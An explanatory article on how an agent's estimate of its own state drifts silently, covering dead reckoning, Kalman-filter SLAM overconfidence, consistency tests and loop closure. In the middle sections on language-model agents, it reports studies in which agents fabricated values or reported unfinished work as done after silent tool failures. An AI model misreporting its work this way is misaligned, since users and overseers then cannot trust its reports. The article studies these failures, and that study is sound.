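# Silent drift in an agent's estimate of its own state

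## What an agent's estimate of its own state is and how it drifts

Any agent that acts over time, such as a walker, a ship, a robot or a program working through a long task, has to keep track of where it is, what it has done and what it has left. It rarely has direct access to these facts, so it acts on an estimate of them. Silent drift happens when that estimate moves away from the truth and stays away, and nothing inside the agent signals a problem.

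People drift without noticing when they try to walk straight through unfamiliar country. For *Walking straight into circles* (2009), Jan Souman, Marc Ernst and colleagues tracked volunteers by satellite as they walked for several hours through a German forest and the Sahara. CORDIS, the European Union's research news service, reports that the four forest walkers who set out under cloud all walked in circles, and three of them crossed their own paths without realising it. The other two had sunshine and kept a nearly perfect straight line. Souman's explanation, in the Max Planck Society's *Walking in circles* (2009), is that small random errors in the senses add up until the direction that feels straight ahead no longer is. The researchers also asked blindfolded people to walk straight, and most circled, sometimes in loops less than 20 metres across. The same person would veer left at one time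 and right at another, which rules out the popular explanation that most people have one leg longer or stronger than the other.

### What the estimate covers

An agent's *state estimate* is what it takes to be its own position, progress, resources, past actions and their results. For a mobile robot, the core of the estimate is position and orientation. *Past, Present, and Future of Simultaneous Localization And Mapping* (Cadena, Carlone and colleagues, 2016) adds velocity, calibration parameters and sensor biases. The biases matter because a robot with the wrong value for its gyroscope's bias will measure every turn incorrectly.

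A language model is a learned function that takes in text and produces more text. Its *context* is the text it takes in when producing its next output. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a language model "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model requests a file or runs a command, reads the result, and chooses its next action. The software that runs this loop is the *harness*. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) lists what the harness controls, including what the model sees, which tools it may call, where state is stored and when it may stop. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness.

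Long tasks produce more text than the context can hold. One remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises the history and starts again from the summary. Another is stored memory, in which the agent writes notes to files outside the context and reads them back later. The agent's state estimate is therefore spread across the context, the summaries and the notes. It includes things like which files the agent has changed, which tests passed and how much money remains. *PABU* (2026), a method for training these agents, builds the estimate around task progress, because reconstructing the whole environment would be intractable and resource-intensive.

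An experimenter scores an estimate by comparing it with the *ground truth*, the agent's actual state, which may be known at the time or established afterwards. *Drift* is a gap between the estimate and the ground truth that persists or grows. Drift is *silent* if it triggers no alarm, exception or visible contradiction inside the agent when it arises.

### How an old error enters a new estimate

An agent does not work out its situation afresh at every moment. It revises the estimate it already had:

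new estimate = f(old estimate, action, observation)

Here f is whatever rule the agent uses, a formula in a robot or a reading of notes and tool results in a language model. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set out an exact version. Their estimate b gives a probability b(s) to every possible state s. After action a and observation o, the new probability of a state s′ is

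b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

T is the chance that the action leads from s to s′, and O is the chance of making that observation in s′. The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action, multiplying by O adjusts these probabilities for the observation, and the divisor makes them add up to one.

In their example, a robot moves along a row of four cells. The third cell is the goal, and it is the only one that looks different from the others. Each move goes the intended way 90% of the time and the opposite way 10% of the time. The robot starts by assigning a probability of one third to being in each of the other three cells. It then moves east twice and does not see the goal after either move. The probability it assigns to being in the easternmost cell rises to 45% after the first move and 74% after the second.

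The sum that produces b′ includes the old estimate b, so any error in b passes into b′ and then into the estimate after that. An observation can shrink the error only if it would have looked different had the estimate been right. Kaelbling and colleagues note that a properly computed b contains everything the past can tell about the present, so the agent may discard its history. This no longer holds if b is computed from a wrong model of how the robot moves. Suppose the robot's wheels took it the wrong way half the time. The correct figure for the easternmost cell after the same two moves would be 17%, but nothing the robot has seen contradicts its 74%. A longer record of moves that never reached the goal might have revealed the faulty wheels, but the update keeps no such record. A language model that keeps a running total has the same weakness, because it computes each total from the previous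 one.

### Dead reckoning and how fast its error grows

The simplest case is an agent that observes nothing outside itself. *Dead reckoning* updates a position using only the agent's measurements of its own movement. The agent starts from a known point and repeatedly adds its speed multiplied by the time elapsed, in the direction of travel. Robots do this by counting wheel turns, called odometry, or by adding up readings from gyroscopes and accelerometers. Borenstein, Everett and colleagues note in their 1997 survey, *Mobile Robot Positioning*, that summing increments this way inevitably accumulates error without bound. They put the drift of a high-quality inertial system, of the kind found in airliners, at about 1,850 metres per hour.

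How fast the error grows depends on its type. If each step adds an independent random error of typical size s, the errors partly cancel. Their variances add up to n·s² after n steps, so the typical total error is s√n. A constant error doesn't cancel, so the total grows in proportion to the number of steps. For example, a robot whose heading is always 1 degree off drifts sideways by the distance travelled times the sine of 1 degree, which is about 17 metres after a kilometre.

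When the heading estimate drifts randomly, the position error grows faster than the distance travelled. *Robust Stereo Ego-motion for Long Distance Navigation*, by Olson, Matthies and colleagues, derives this for a prototype Mars rover that estimated its motion from pairs of camera images. The heading error is a sum of independent errors, so it grows with the square root of the distance d. The position error accumulates the heading error over the whole path, so it grows as d to the power 3/2. If the heading picks up a random error of σ radians per metre, the typical sideways error after d metres is σ·d^(3/2)/√3, so travelling ten times as far makes the error about 32 times as large.

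| Source of error | After 100 m | After 1 km | After 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent error of 1 cm in each metre | 10 cm | 32 cm | 1 m |
| Constant heading error of 1 degree | 1.7 m | 17 m | 175 m |
| Heading that picks up a random 0.1 degree in each metre | 1 m | 32 m | 1 km |

The 3/2 rule holds while the heading error is still small. Once the error is large, the agent no longer heads in any particular direction. Cheung, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Animal navigation* that if an agent steers by internal senses alone, its expected displacement (its average end point over many walks, measured from the start) has a limit, even after infinitely many steps. With a random turning error of 1 degree per step, the limit is about 6,600 step lengths. A single walk may end farther out, but in an unpredictable direction.

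Engineers can measure the systematic part of the error and correct for it. In a test that Borenstein and colleagues describe, a robot drives around a square with 4-metre sides, five times clockwise and five times anticlockwise, and the tester compares the computed return position with the real one. The robot drives both ways because two faults that offset each other in one direction add up in the other. Calibration from this test cut the systematic error of one robot model from an average of 330 millimetres to 24. Calibration does not correct errors from wheel slip or bumps in the floor, because they do not repeat.

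### The Kalman filter

Most vehicles combine dead reckoning with some outside measurement. The standard method is the *Kalman filter*, which averages a prediction and a measurement according to how uncertain each is. The filter keeps an estimate and a *covariance*, which is the uncertainty the filter calculates for that estimate. *A simple derivation of the Kalman filter* (2026) makes explicit that the previous estimate, its covariance and the current measurement are enough to compute the next estimate, given a model of how the system moves and how its sensors behave.

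At each step the filter predicts what the sensor should read. The actual reading minus this prediction is called the *innovation*. The filter multiplies the innovation by a factor called the gain and adds the result to the estimate. *Kalman filter demystified* (2018) explains the intuition that the gain should be lower when the sensor is noisier and higher when the state is more uncertain.

Suppose dead reckoning puts a vehicle at 100 metres, give or take 2, and a sensor accurate to 4 metres reads 103. The innovation is 3 metres. The gain is 2²/(2² + 4²), or 0.2, so the estimate moves to 100.6 metres and its stated uncertainty falls to about 1.8. Innovations here should typically be about 4.5 metres (the square root of 2² + 4²), so 3 is unremarkable, but 30 would be a reason to raise an alarm. The calculation doesn't use the true position, so the stated uncertainty can shrink while the actual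 error grows.

### Why nothing raises an alarm

An innovation is the difference between a sensor reading and the reading predicted from the estimate. Suppose a robot in a corridor estimates that it is at 50 metres when it is really at 52. Its laser detects a door 5 metres ahead, so it records the door on its map at 55 metres, though the door is really at 57. After the robot moves forward a metre, its estimate is 51 and the map predicts a door 4 metres ahead. The laser also measures 4 metres, so the innovation is zero. The estimate and the map share the same 2-metre error, and every further sighting of the door will seem to confirm both.

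An agent's estimate of its own state can be internally consistent and still wrong. *Semantic Visual Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2025), a survey of camera-based mapping, describes how small errors in locally consistent tracking accumulate into significant drift over a long route. An agent's estimate of its progress through a task can drift too. In a simulated run from *Dual-Anchoring* (2026), a study of robots that follow written directions, the baseline system turned too early because its internal state no longer matched its actual progress along the route.

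With language-model agents, the error often arrives in a tool result. A broken tool usually returns an error message or times out, but *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) deals with tools that return a wrong answer without raising an error. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) injected faults into the tools of working agents and found that 6–26% of the faulted runs ended in a confident fabrication. Faults that returned partial data were the worst, at up to 38%, while outright refusals mostly led to honest failure. The study traces the fabrications to "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts the bad data when it first receives it, before any retry. Sound reasoning then carries the error forward.

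### How an agent can find out

*Loop closure* means recognising a place visited before and using the match to correct the estimate of the path travelled since. A tourist who thinks the station is a mile behind, then walks past it and recognises it, can correct that mistake. Without loop closures, as Cadena and colleagues put it, a robot interprets the world as an "infinite corridor" in which every place is new. The method needs a route that returns, a record of the first visit and reliable recognition. The three forest walkers returned to places they had visited but did not reliably recognise them. A robot can also wrongly match two different places that look alike.

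A *consistency check* tests whether pieces of information the agent already holds agree with each other, or whether new readings agree with predictions. If a fuel gauge still shows a full tank 600 kilometres after the last fill-up, the driver knows that something is wrong, though not yet what. Testing the size of an innovation is one such check. A consistency check works only if the two things compared do not share the same error, which is why the robot with the misplaced door passes. A consistent estimate is also not necessarily useful. *Beyond Memory* (2026), which gives language-model agents an explicit record of the current state and validates each update, still had to look separately for "Belief Trapping", where the agent goes on acting without meaningful progress.

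An *external anchor* is evidence about the state that does not depend on the agent's own estimate. A bank statement is an anchor for someone who keeps a tally of spending at home, and the sun was one for the walkers. Olson and colleagues simulated periodically correcting the rover's heading with a compass or sun sensor, and the position error grew linearly with distance instead of as the 3/2 power of distance. An error below 1% of the distance was achievable in their simulations. An anchor has to be available and accurate, and the agent has to consult it. Borenstein and colleagues warn that power lines and steel structures distort the magnetic field a compass relies on. An anchor also corrects only what it measures. The sun gives direction but not position, and the walkers who could see it still veered at times, though they did not circle.

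### Failures that resemble it

Drift requires a wrong item in the agent's estimate of its own state that later steps build on. A language model that gets the date of a treaty wrong has made a false statement, but its estimate of its own situation may still be accurate, and later steps may not build on the mistake. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses "state drift" more narrowly, only for cases where the relevant information is in the context but the agent acts on an outdated or incomplete version, so better retrieval would not help. The outdated version is an example of *stale state*, a superseded value that an agent still acts on although the newer one is available to it.

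Goal drift is different from drift in an agent's estimate of its own state. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall task, as when an agent keeps searching a topic after it has found the key information. Such an agent may still have an accurate estimate of its state. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two failures that are both called drift. In the first, the original intention is missing from later contexts. In the second, the agent refers to something grounded in its own earlier text when it should refer to an observation. Only the second is a wrong state estimate, and the two need different repairs. Goal drift and errors in the state estimate can still be linked in practice. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes goal drift to biases that build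 up in an agent's memory, which would make a corrupted record one of its causes.

Knowingly false reporting is the hardest to tell apart from honest error, because in both cases the agent may report that unfinished work is done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls any such mismatch between claim and system state "false success", a definition that covers both. Telling them apart requires knowing what information the agent had. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents whose tools had failed asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signalled the failure, and agents that received the signal reported the failure honestly, so the false reports look like error rather than deceit. In the silent-failure tests in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement*,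 however, agents still reported a count in 64.4% of runs after an explicit warning that it was suspect, even though their stated confidence dropped and many mentioned the warning. A short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%, so much of the problem there came from a default of always giving a number rather than from the agents' information about their own situation.

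## A robot filter that grows more certain as its error grows

A robot in an unfamiliar building has to map the building and work out its own position at the same time, because each depends on the other. Doing this from the robot's own sensor readings is called *simultaneous localization and mapping*, or SLAM. In the late 1980s Smith, Self and Cheeseman developed a version based on the Kalman filter, and for over a decade most roboticists assumed it was theoretically sound. Julier and Uhlmann (2001), in *A Counter Example to the Theory of Simultaneous Localization and Map Building*, found a simple case in which it fails. A simulated vehicle receives no information about its heading, yet the uncertainty its filter calculates for that heading keeps shrinking.

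### One filter for the robot and the map

Smith and colleagues put the robot and the map into a single state estimate. For a robot on a flat floor with one landmark, the estimate has five numbers: the robot's position (x_v, y_v), its heading θ, and the landmark's position (x_b, y_b). Each additional landmark adds two. The covariance P is a table with a row and a column for each number. Its diagonal holds the variance of each number (the square of its typical error), and the other entries describe how the errors in each pair of numbers vary together.

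The links matter because the robot places landmarks from its own estimated position. The robot in the corridor, whose estimate was 2 metres short, also recorded the door 2 metres short. If later evidence moves the robot's estimate forward, the door's recorded position should move too, and the linking entries make the filter move it. A filter without them counts the same information more than once.

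The ordinary Kalman filter assumes that readings depend on the state in a straight-line way. A laser scanner's readings do not. It measures the range r to a landmark and the bearing φ, which is the landmark's direction relative to the way the vehicle faces:

r = √((x_b − x_v)² + (y_b − y_v)²)

φ = arctan((y_b − y_v) / (x_b − x_v)) − θ

The *extended Kalman filter* replaces these curves with straight lines that touch them at the current estimate. The slopes of those lines form a table called the *Jacobian*, H. Each entry gives the change in one reading for a small change in one number of the state. The filter then updates as follows:

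S = H P Hᵀ + R

W = P Hᵀ S⁻¹

new estimate = old estimate + W ν

new P = P − W S Wᵀ

Here ν is the innovation, R is the covariance of the sensor noise, S is the covariance that the innovation should have, and W is the gain. The last line does not contain ν, so a reading reduces the stated uncertainty by an amount that depends on the slopes and the assumed noise, whether or not the reading agreed with the prediction. If the slopes are wrong, P can shrink too far, and a surprising reading will not increase it again.

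*Analysis and Improvement of the Consistency of Extended Kalman Filter based SLAM* (Huang, Mourikis and Roumeliotis, 2008) gives the usual standard for judging P, the covariance the filter calculates. An estimator is *consistent* if its errors average zero and their actual covariance is no larger than P. If it is inconsistent, its user cannot tell how accurate the estimates are. Because SLAM is a nonlinear problem, no one can prove in advance that a filter will be consistent, so researchers have to test for it.

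### A vehicle that stands still

Julier and Uhlmann's vehicle is stationary at the origin of the map. Its starting uncertainty (one standard deviation) is 0.7 metres in each direction and 5 degrees in heading. It repeatedly measures one stationary beacon at (97.89, 70.1), about 120 metres away, with a sensor whose typical errors are 0.5 metres in range and 1 degree in bearing.

Repeated readings average out the sensor noise, so they locate the beacon relative to the vehicle more and more precisely. They give no information about which way the vehicle faces, because the vehicle can check its heading only against a beacon that it placed on the map using that same heading. So the heading estimate should stay at its initial value, and its uncertainty should stay at 5 degrees.

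At the first sighting, the filter places the beacon at

x_b = x_v + r cos(θ + φ), y_b = y_v + r sin(θ + φ)

Let G be the Jacobian of this step, which gives the shift in the beacon's recorded position for a small change in the vehicle's position or heading. Let H_v and H_b be the parts of H that belong to the vehicle and the beacon. Julier and Uhlmann prove that the vehicle's estimate stays unchanged if and only if, at every step,

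H_v + H_b G = 0

(The published version has a minus sign because it defines H_b with the opposite sign.) If the vehicle had started from a slightly different heading, it would have placed the beacon in a correspondingly different spot, and the two changes would cancel, leaving the predicted reading the same. The condition requires the filter's slopes to reproduce that cancellation. In a linear problem the slopes are constant, so if they cancel once they always cancel. Here G keeps its value from the first sighting, while the filter recomputes H_b at each step from its latest estimate of the beacon.

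The slopes for the vehicle's position always cancel, but those for its heading cancel only while the beacon's estimated place relative to the vehicle stays as the filter first recorded it. It rarely does, because the first reading was noisy and later readings revise the estimate. Suppose the revision changes the beacon's estimated direction by 1 degree. Turning the vehicle and the beacon together by 5 degrees would leave the distance between them at 120 metres, but the filter's mismatched slopes imply that it would change by 120 × sin 1° × 0.087 (5 degrees in radians), or about 18 centimetres. The filter therefore treats range readings as evidence about heading. With a sensor error of half a metre, each reading is weak evidence, but the filter adds up the evidence from all of them.

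In the simulation, the estimate of x_v stayed fixed, as it should. The heading estimate began to move immediately, and by the end of the run its stated variance had fallen below 6% of the initial value, which means the stated uncertainty fell from 5 degrees to about 1.2 degrees. At a distance of 120 metres, this is equivalent to the sideways uncertainty in the beacon's position falling from about 10 metres to less than 3 metres, so the estimate of the beacon became inconsistent too.

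A variation on this experiment is less convincing. At the tenth step the vehicle jumps to (50, 50), and the filter receives the exact displacement along the map's axes. The stated uncertainty then drops sharply, which Julier and Uhlmann count as further inconsistency. But some of that drop is justified, because the vehicle's heading can be calculated from the direction of its move on the map and sightings of one beacon before and after the move.

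They also argued that a moving vehicle would have the problem even if the filter computed its slopes at the true state. Huang and Dissanayake (2007), in *Convergence and Consistency Analysis for Extended Kalman Filter based SLAM*, proved this false for a vehicle that measures its motion relative to its own heading, as wheel odometry does. When the filter computes its slopes at the true state, readings of one landmark from two places add no false information. A real filter cannot do this, because it has only an estimate of the true state.

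### Sound at 3,000 steps, inconsistent by 5,000

Julier and Uhlmann's proof covers only a stationary vehicle. To find out whether a moving one has the same fault, they simulated a vehicle driving in a circle among five beacons, with random disturbances to its speed and steering. For the first 3,000 timesteps, or ten minutes of simulated driving, the errors appeared to settle within two of the filter's estimated standard deviations, so the filter would have seemed satisfactory in a test that ended there.

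The same simulation ran to 16,000 timesteps. The map became inconsistent before timestep 5,000, after about 1,000 updates of each beacon. Each reading adds only a little false information, so the stated uncertainty takes many readings to fall clearly below the actual error.

Julier and Uhlmann suggested two reasons why nobody had noticed the divergence. Most published experiments showed only the first few hundred timesteps, and the few long ones had all used a compass. A compass measures the vehicle's absolute heading, which the beacons cannot, so it filters out the heading error and greatly slows the divergence. They concluded that short runs cannot fully establish the consistency of any map-building algorithm. Their result also implies that a long test needs the same sensors the robot will have in use, since a filter that passes with a compass may fail without one.

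### Three directions that no reading can reveal

Replacing a curve with a straight line introduces an error, and one might expect that error to make a filter too cautious about as often as it makes it too confident. Huang and Dissanayake noticed that the SLAM literature reported only overconfidence. They explain why with two noisy measurements of the difference between two unknown numbers:

x − y ≈ 99.8

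x − y ≈ 100.1

The difference is about 100, and x and y themselves could be anything. Now suppose that linearising at two slightly different estimates turns these into

1.01x − y ≈ 99.8

0.99x − y ≈ 100.1

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.02x ≈ −0.3, so x is about −15 and y about −115. The two equations now have a definite solution, but only because the slopes, 1.01 and 0.99, differ. This mismatch makes separate readings of one quantity look like readings of two, so the error seems to add information.

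Huang, Mourikis and Roumeliotis found the same thing happening in the full SLAM problem. They call a change in the state *unobservable* if it leaves every reading the same. If the robot and all its landmarks shift together, no range or bearing changes, and the same is true if they all rotate together. With the state in the order (x_v, y_v, θ, x_b, y_b), the three unobservable directions are:

n₁ = (1, 0, 0, 1, 0), a shift along x

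n₂ = (0, 1, 0, 0, 1), a shift along y

n₃ = (−y_v, x_v, 1, −y_b, x_b), a small rotation about the origin

They then worked out which directions are unobservable in the filter's linearised model. They stacked the slopes from a whole series of timesteps into one matrix. After removing a factor that does not affect the result, each timestep contributes a pair of rows of the form

[ −I, −J(p_b − p_v), I ]

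where p_b is the beacon's position, p_v is the vehicle's position at the start of the series, I is the identity matrix and J is a quarter turn. If the slopes come from the true state, every timestep contributes the same pair of rows. However many readings the vehicle takes, they fix only two combinations of the five numbers, and the other three directions stay open.

A real filter computes the slopes from its estimates. The beacon's estimated position changes with each update, and corrections to the vehicle's own position also enter the middle entry. The pairs of rows now differ, like the two equations with 1.01 and 0.99, and together they fix three combinations. The only unobservable directions left are the two shifts, because n₁ and n₂ contain no estimated quantities. The filter now treats the rotation as observable and gains what Huang and colleagues call "spurious information" about heading.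 Heading errors are linked to errors in every position, so the false certainty about heading reduces the stated uncertainty of the whole map. Their 2007 technical report of the same title shows that Julier and Uhlmann's condition is the special case of this result for a robot that does not move.

How much false certainty accumulates depends on the initial uncertainty in the heading. Huang and Dissanayake prove that for a stationary robot the stated heading variance can fall to zero as readings accumulate. When they simulated 1,000 updates with an initial heading uncertainty of about 10 degrees, the landmark's stated uncertainty fell far below the theoretical limit. With an initial uncertainty of 1.8 degrees, the effect was too small to see. They suggest that large maps built by joining small ones may do better because the heading stays fairly certain within each small map.

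Increasing R, the sensor noise the filter assumes, cannot restore the lost direction, because R does not appear in the matrix of slopes. This is a common response to an overconfident filter, but a larger R gives every reading less weight, so true and false information both arrive more slowly. Julier and Uhlmann had reached the same conclusion for the stationary vehicle, showing that if its heading estimate changes for one value of R, it changes for every finite value.

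### Two tests of consistency

The most direct test compares the actual error with the stated covariance. The *normalised estimation error squared*, or NEES, is

NEES = (x − x̂)ᵀ P⁻¹ (x − x̂)

where x is the true state and x̂ the estimate. For a single number, this is the squared error divided by the stated variance. If the filter is consistent and its errors follow a normal distribution with the stated covariance, the NEES averages the number of quantities in the state. That is 3 for a robot's position and heading on a flat floor, 2 for a landmark and 1 for heading alone. Much higher values mean overconfidence.

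Suppose five simulated runs of the stationary vehicle end with heading errors of 4, −5, 2, −6 and 3 degrees. The errors average −0.4 degrees, which shows no sign of bias. Their squares sum to 90. With the original stated variance of 25 square degrees, the average NEES is 90/(5 × 25), or 0.72, which is unremarkable for five runs. If the filter has cut the stated variance to 6% of that, or 1.5, the same errors give an average NEES of 12.

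A single run can't show whether a filter is consistent, because one large error might be bad luck. Even with five independent runs, a consistent filter's average normalized squared error for one quantity falls between about 0.2 and 2.6 in 95% of cases. With 100 runs, the range narrows to about 0.7 to 1.3. The test also requires the true state, so researchers usually run it in simulation, where they know the true state at every step and can repeat a run with fresh noise.

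A robot at work does not have the true state, but it does have the innovation and its predicted covariance S, both of which the filter already computes. The *normalised innovation squared*, or NIS, is

NIS = νᵀ S⁻¹ ν

For a consistent filter, the normalised innovation squared (NIS) averages the number of quantities in the reading, which is 2 for a range and a bearing. At Julier and Uhlmann's second sighting, the innovation covariance S is the new reading's noise variance plus that of the first reading, which placed the beacon. The total is 0.5 square metres for range and 2 square degrees for bearing. If the innovation is 0.6 metres and 1.5 degrees, the NIS is 0.6²/0.5 + 1.5²/2, or about 1.8. This reading is normal, because a consistent filter's NIS is below 6 about 95% of the time. An innovation of 3 metres in range would give at least 18. Engineers also use the NIS to decide whether to reject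 a measurement, a practice that went badly wrong on one of the spacecraft discussed later.

The NIS can miss this filter's error. Suppose the vehicle faces along the x axis, so the beacon's true bearing is 35.6 degrees. The filter's heading is 5 degrees too high, and it used that heading to place the beacon, so the beacon's direction on its map is 40.6 degrees. The predicted bearing is 40.6 − 5, or 35.6 degrees, and the predicted range is 120 metres. Both are correct, so the innovation contains only sensor noise and the NIS is normal. The NEES for heading, which the robot cannot compute itself, is 5²/25, or 1, at the start of the run and about 17 once the stated variance has fallen to 1.5.

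Sansoni and Tosetti (2026), in *The SLAM Confidence Trap*, argue that mapping research has largely stopped checking consistency. Two test datasets published in 2012, one for indoor robots and one for self-driving cars, made the error of the estimated path the standard score, and statistical tests of the stated uncertainty became rare. Sansoni and Tosetti want researchers to develop measures that detect overconfidence. Their main evidence for the trend is a count of publications that mention particular terms, which is only a rough guide to what researchers tested. Even so, path error is calculated without P, so a filter can score well while stating an uncertainty that is far too small.

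### Filters that preserve the lost direction

Huang, Mourikis and Roumeliotis repaired the filter by changing which estimates it uses to compute the slopes. In their *first-estimates Jacobian* filter, the slopes for a landmark always use the first estimate of that landmark's position. The slopes for the robot's motion use the filter's prediction of each position before any reading corrected it. The estimates still update normally. Every timestep then adds the same pair of rows to the matrix, and the filter again has all three unobservable directions.

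They tested this in two scenarios, simulating each 100 times. In one, the robot kept exploring new ground, and in the other it drove around a circle ten times. As a benchmark, they used an "ideal" filter, which took its slopes from the true state. They also tested a robot-centred filter, an earlier remedy that stores landmark positions relative to the robot. The table gives averages over the runs. The NEES covers the robot's position and heading, so a consistent filter should score about 3.

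| Filter | NEES, exploring | NEES, ten loops | Position error, exploring | Position error, ten loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.05 | 12.79 | 4.61 m | 0.98 m |
| Robot-centred | 5.92 | 6.70 | 3.89 m | 0.75 m |
| First-estimates | 4.07 | 3.68 | 3.87 m | 0.70 m |
| Ideal | 4.16 | 3.05 | 3.86 m | 0.69 m |

The standard filter's position error was much smaller on the loops, where the robot kept returning to landmarks it had already mapped, but its NEES was higher because its estimated uncertainty had shrunk even more than its error. The first-estimates filter nearly matched the ideal one even though its slopes were less accurate than the standard filter's, so keeping the slopes compatible with each other mattered more than making each one as accurate as possible. Huang and colleagues set the sensor noise higher than is typical in practice to make the effect visible, so a real robot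 may show a smaller gap.

This repair depends on first estimates, so if the robot's first view of a landmark was poor, the filter keeps using slopes from a position it has since corrected. Barrau and Bonnabel (2016), in *An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties*, avoid this by changing how the filter measures error. The standard filter subtracts the estimate from the truth coordinate by coordinate. A rotation of the map then moves each point by an amount that depends on where the point is, which is why n₃ contains positions. Their *invariant* filter in effect first removes from each position error the part that a heading error would cause by swinging the point around the origin. In these coordinates a rotation changes only the heading entry, and n₃ becomes (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) everywhere. Because n₃ no longer contains estimated quantities, linearisation preserves the rotation as it does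 the shifts, and the filter can use its latest estimates throughout.

An invariant filter needs error coordinates suited to the problem, and designers have largely relied on experience to find them. More recent work makes the search systematic. Hao, Tian and He (2025), in *A Transformation-based Consistent Estimation Framework*, prove for a general class of nonlinear systems that the filter keeps the correct unobservable directions if and only if those directions do not depend on the state. They also give two ways to construct coordinates in which this is true. Song, Zhao and Huang (2024), in *Affine EKF*, had already proved a similar result under somewhat narrower conditions and developed a step-by-step method from it. One version of the method runs the standard filter unchanged and corrects its covariance after each update, which takes only a few extra lines of code.

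The same fault occurs in three dimensions, where a map can shift in three directions and rotate about three axes without changing any relative reading. *Consistent Distributed Invariant EKF SLAM with Point and Object Features* (2026) proves that its linearised model gains no information in these six directions. Systems that combine a camera with accelerometers and gyroscopes can determine their tilt by sensing gravity, which leaves only the three shifts and rotation about the vertical undetermined. *T-ESKF* (2025) shows that the standard filter for such systems wrongly treats this rotation as observable, and fixes the fault with a change of coordinates. *Equivariant Filter Transformations for Consistent and Efficient Visual–Inertial Navigation* (2026) finds that even filters designed around a system's symmetries can gain false heading information if the unobservable direction depends on the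 state in their coordinates.

Song and colleagues compared several of these filters in sets of 50 simulated runs. They divided the NEES by the number of estimated quantities, so a consistent filter scores about 1. In a typical mapping problem with low sensor noise, the standard filter scored 1.29 for the robot's position and heading, the first-estimates filter 1.08, and the invariant and affine filters about 1.0. Position error was 0.57 metres with the standard filter, 0.47 with the first-estimates filter, and 0.45 with the other two.

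In another test by Song and colleagues, all the landmarks lay on a horizontal plane of known height. No invariant filter could use that fact, so they ran one that ignored it. It was consistent, scoring 1.03 against the standard filter's 1.61, but its position error was larger, at 1.17 metres against 0.99. The affine filter, which used the known height, scored 1.04 and had an error of 0.73 metres.

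## How a mapping robot corrects its path when it returns to a known place

Even with a consistent filter, a robot's position error grows while it explores new ground. When the robot recognises a place it has already visited, it can remove much of that error, a correction called loop closure. ORB-SLAM, a family of open-source mapping systems that use cameras, works this way. *ORB-SLAM* (Mur-Artal, Montiel and Tardós, 2015) describes the original version, which uses a single camera. *ORB-SLAM3* (Campos, Elvira and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version that can also use motion sensors and recognises more of the places it revisits.

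### Recognising the place

ORB-SLAM stores selected images, called keyframes, and picks out a thousand or more small corner-like features in each. It assigns every feature to an entry in a fixed vocabulary of "visual words", so a list of words summarises the image. An index lists the keyframes that contain each word, which makes the search fast. In a map of about 4,500 keyframes, finding candidate matches took 14 milliseconds. The search compares images and does not use the robot's estimated position, so even a large drift in that estimate does not prevent a match.

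Similar lists of words are weak evidence that two images show the same place. Campos and colleagues put the raw search's *precision* (the share of accepted matches that are correct) and *recall* (the share of true revisits that it finds) at roughly 50–80%. ORB-SLAM3 therefore takes the three most similar keyframes and tests the geometry of each. It repeatedly picks three pairs of matching map points, computes the movement that would bring one set onto the other, and counts how many other pairs agree. If enough pairs agree with the best movement, the system refines it with further matching points and looks for three overlapping keyframes that confirm it. A robot that senses gravity can also reject any match that would tilt the map.

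An accepted match gives the robot's present position relative to its position on the first visit. ORB-SLAM3 uses this relative position to join the two ends of the loop, merges the points it had mapped twice, and spreads the correction along the rest of the path. It can then run *bundle adjustment*, which recalculates all the camera positions and map points together to fit the images.

### The pose graph

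A *pose* is a position and an orientation. A *pose graph* has a node for each pose along the robot's path and a link for each measurement of one pose relative to another. Odometry supplies the links between consecutive poses, and a loop closure adds a link between two poses that may be far apart in time. Olivastri, Pretto and Fischer (2026), in *TACO*, give the standard cost that the adjustment minimises:

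cost = Σ e_ijᵀ Ω_ij e_ij

Here e_ij is the difference between the measured link from pose i to pose j and the link that the current estimates imply. Ω_ij is the inverse of the measurement's covariance, so more certain measurements get more weight. Because the errors are squared, this is a *least-squares* adjustment.

Before the first loop closure, the robot computes its path by adding up odometry measurements. The path therefore fits every measurement exactly, and the residual error is zero even if the final position is 50 metres off.

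Suppose a robot drives around a square with 10-metre sides and stops exactly where it started, but its odometry puts the end point 0.8 metres east of the start. Assume that the headings are correct and the match with the starting place is exact. The corrections to the four legs, d₁ to d₄, must add up to 0.8 metres westward. If the legs are equally uncertain, the adjustment minimises d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄², which is smallest when the four corrections are equal. Each correction is 0.2 metres, so the three corners shift west by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 metres and the end point by 0.8.

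The closure shows the total error but not where it arose. If a wheel slipped on the first leg and the other three legs were accurate, all three corners were 0.8 metres too far east. After the correction, they are still off by 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 metres. If the slip happened on the last leg, the corners were right before the closure, and the correction moved them to the wrong places. The stated uncertainties can help if they are accurate. If the robot had known that the first leg was twice as uncertain as each of the others, it would have given that leg four times their variance and four sevenths of the correction, or 0.46 metres.

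Some errors leave no gap to correct when the robot returns to its starting point. If its wheels are 1% smaller than its software assumes, it records a square path with 10-metre sides as one with 10.1-metre sides, which still ends where it began.

### Measured drift

Researchers usually score a path with the *absolute trajectory error*. They shift and rotate the whole estimated path to fit the true one as closely as possible, then take the root mean square of the remaining distances between corresponding points. A single camera cannot measure absolute size, so for single-camera systems they also rescale the path, which removes any overall scale error from the score. The *relative pose error* compares the movement between consecutive poses with the true movement, so it measures local accuracy. If all the error in the square arose on the first leg, closing the loop reduces the relative error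 only from 0.40 to 0.35 metres, although it reduces the error at the end point from 0.8 metres to zero.

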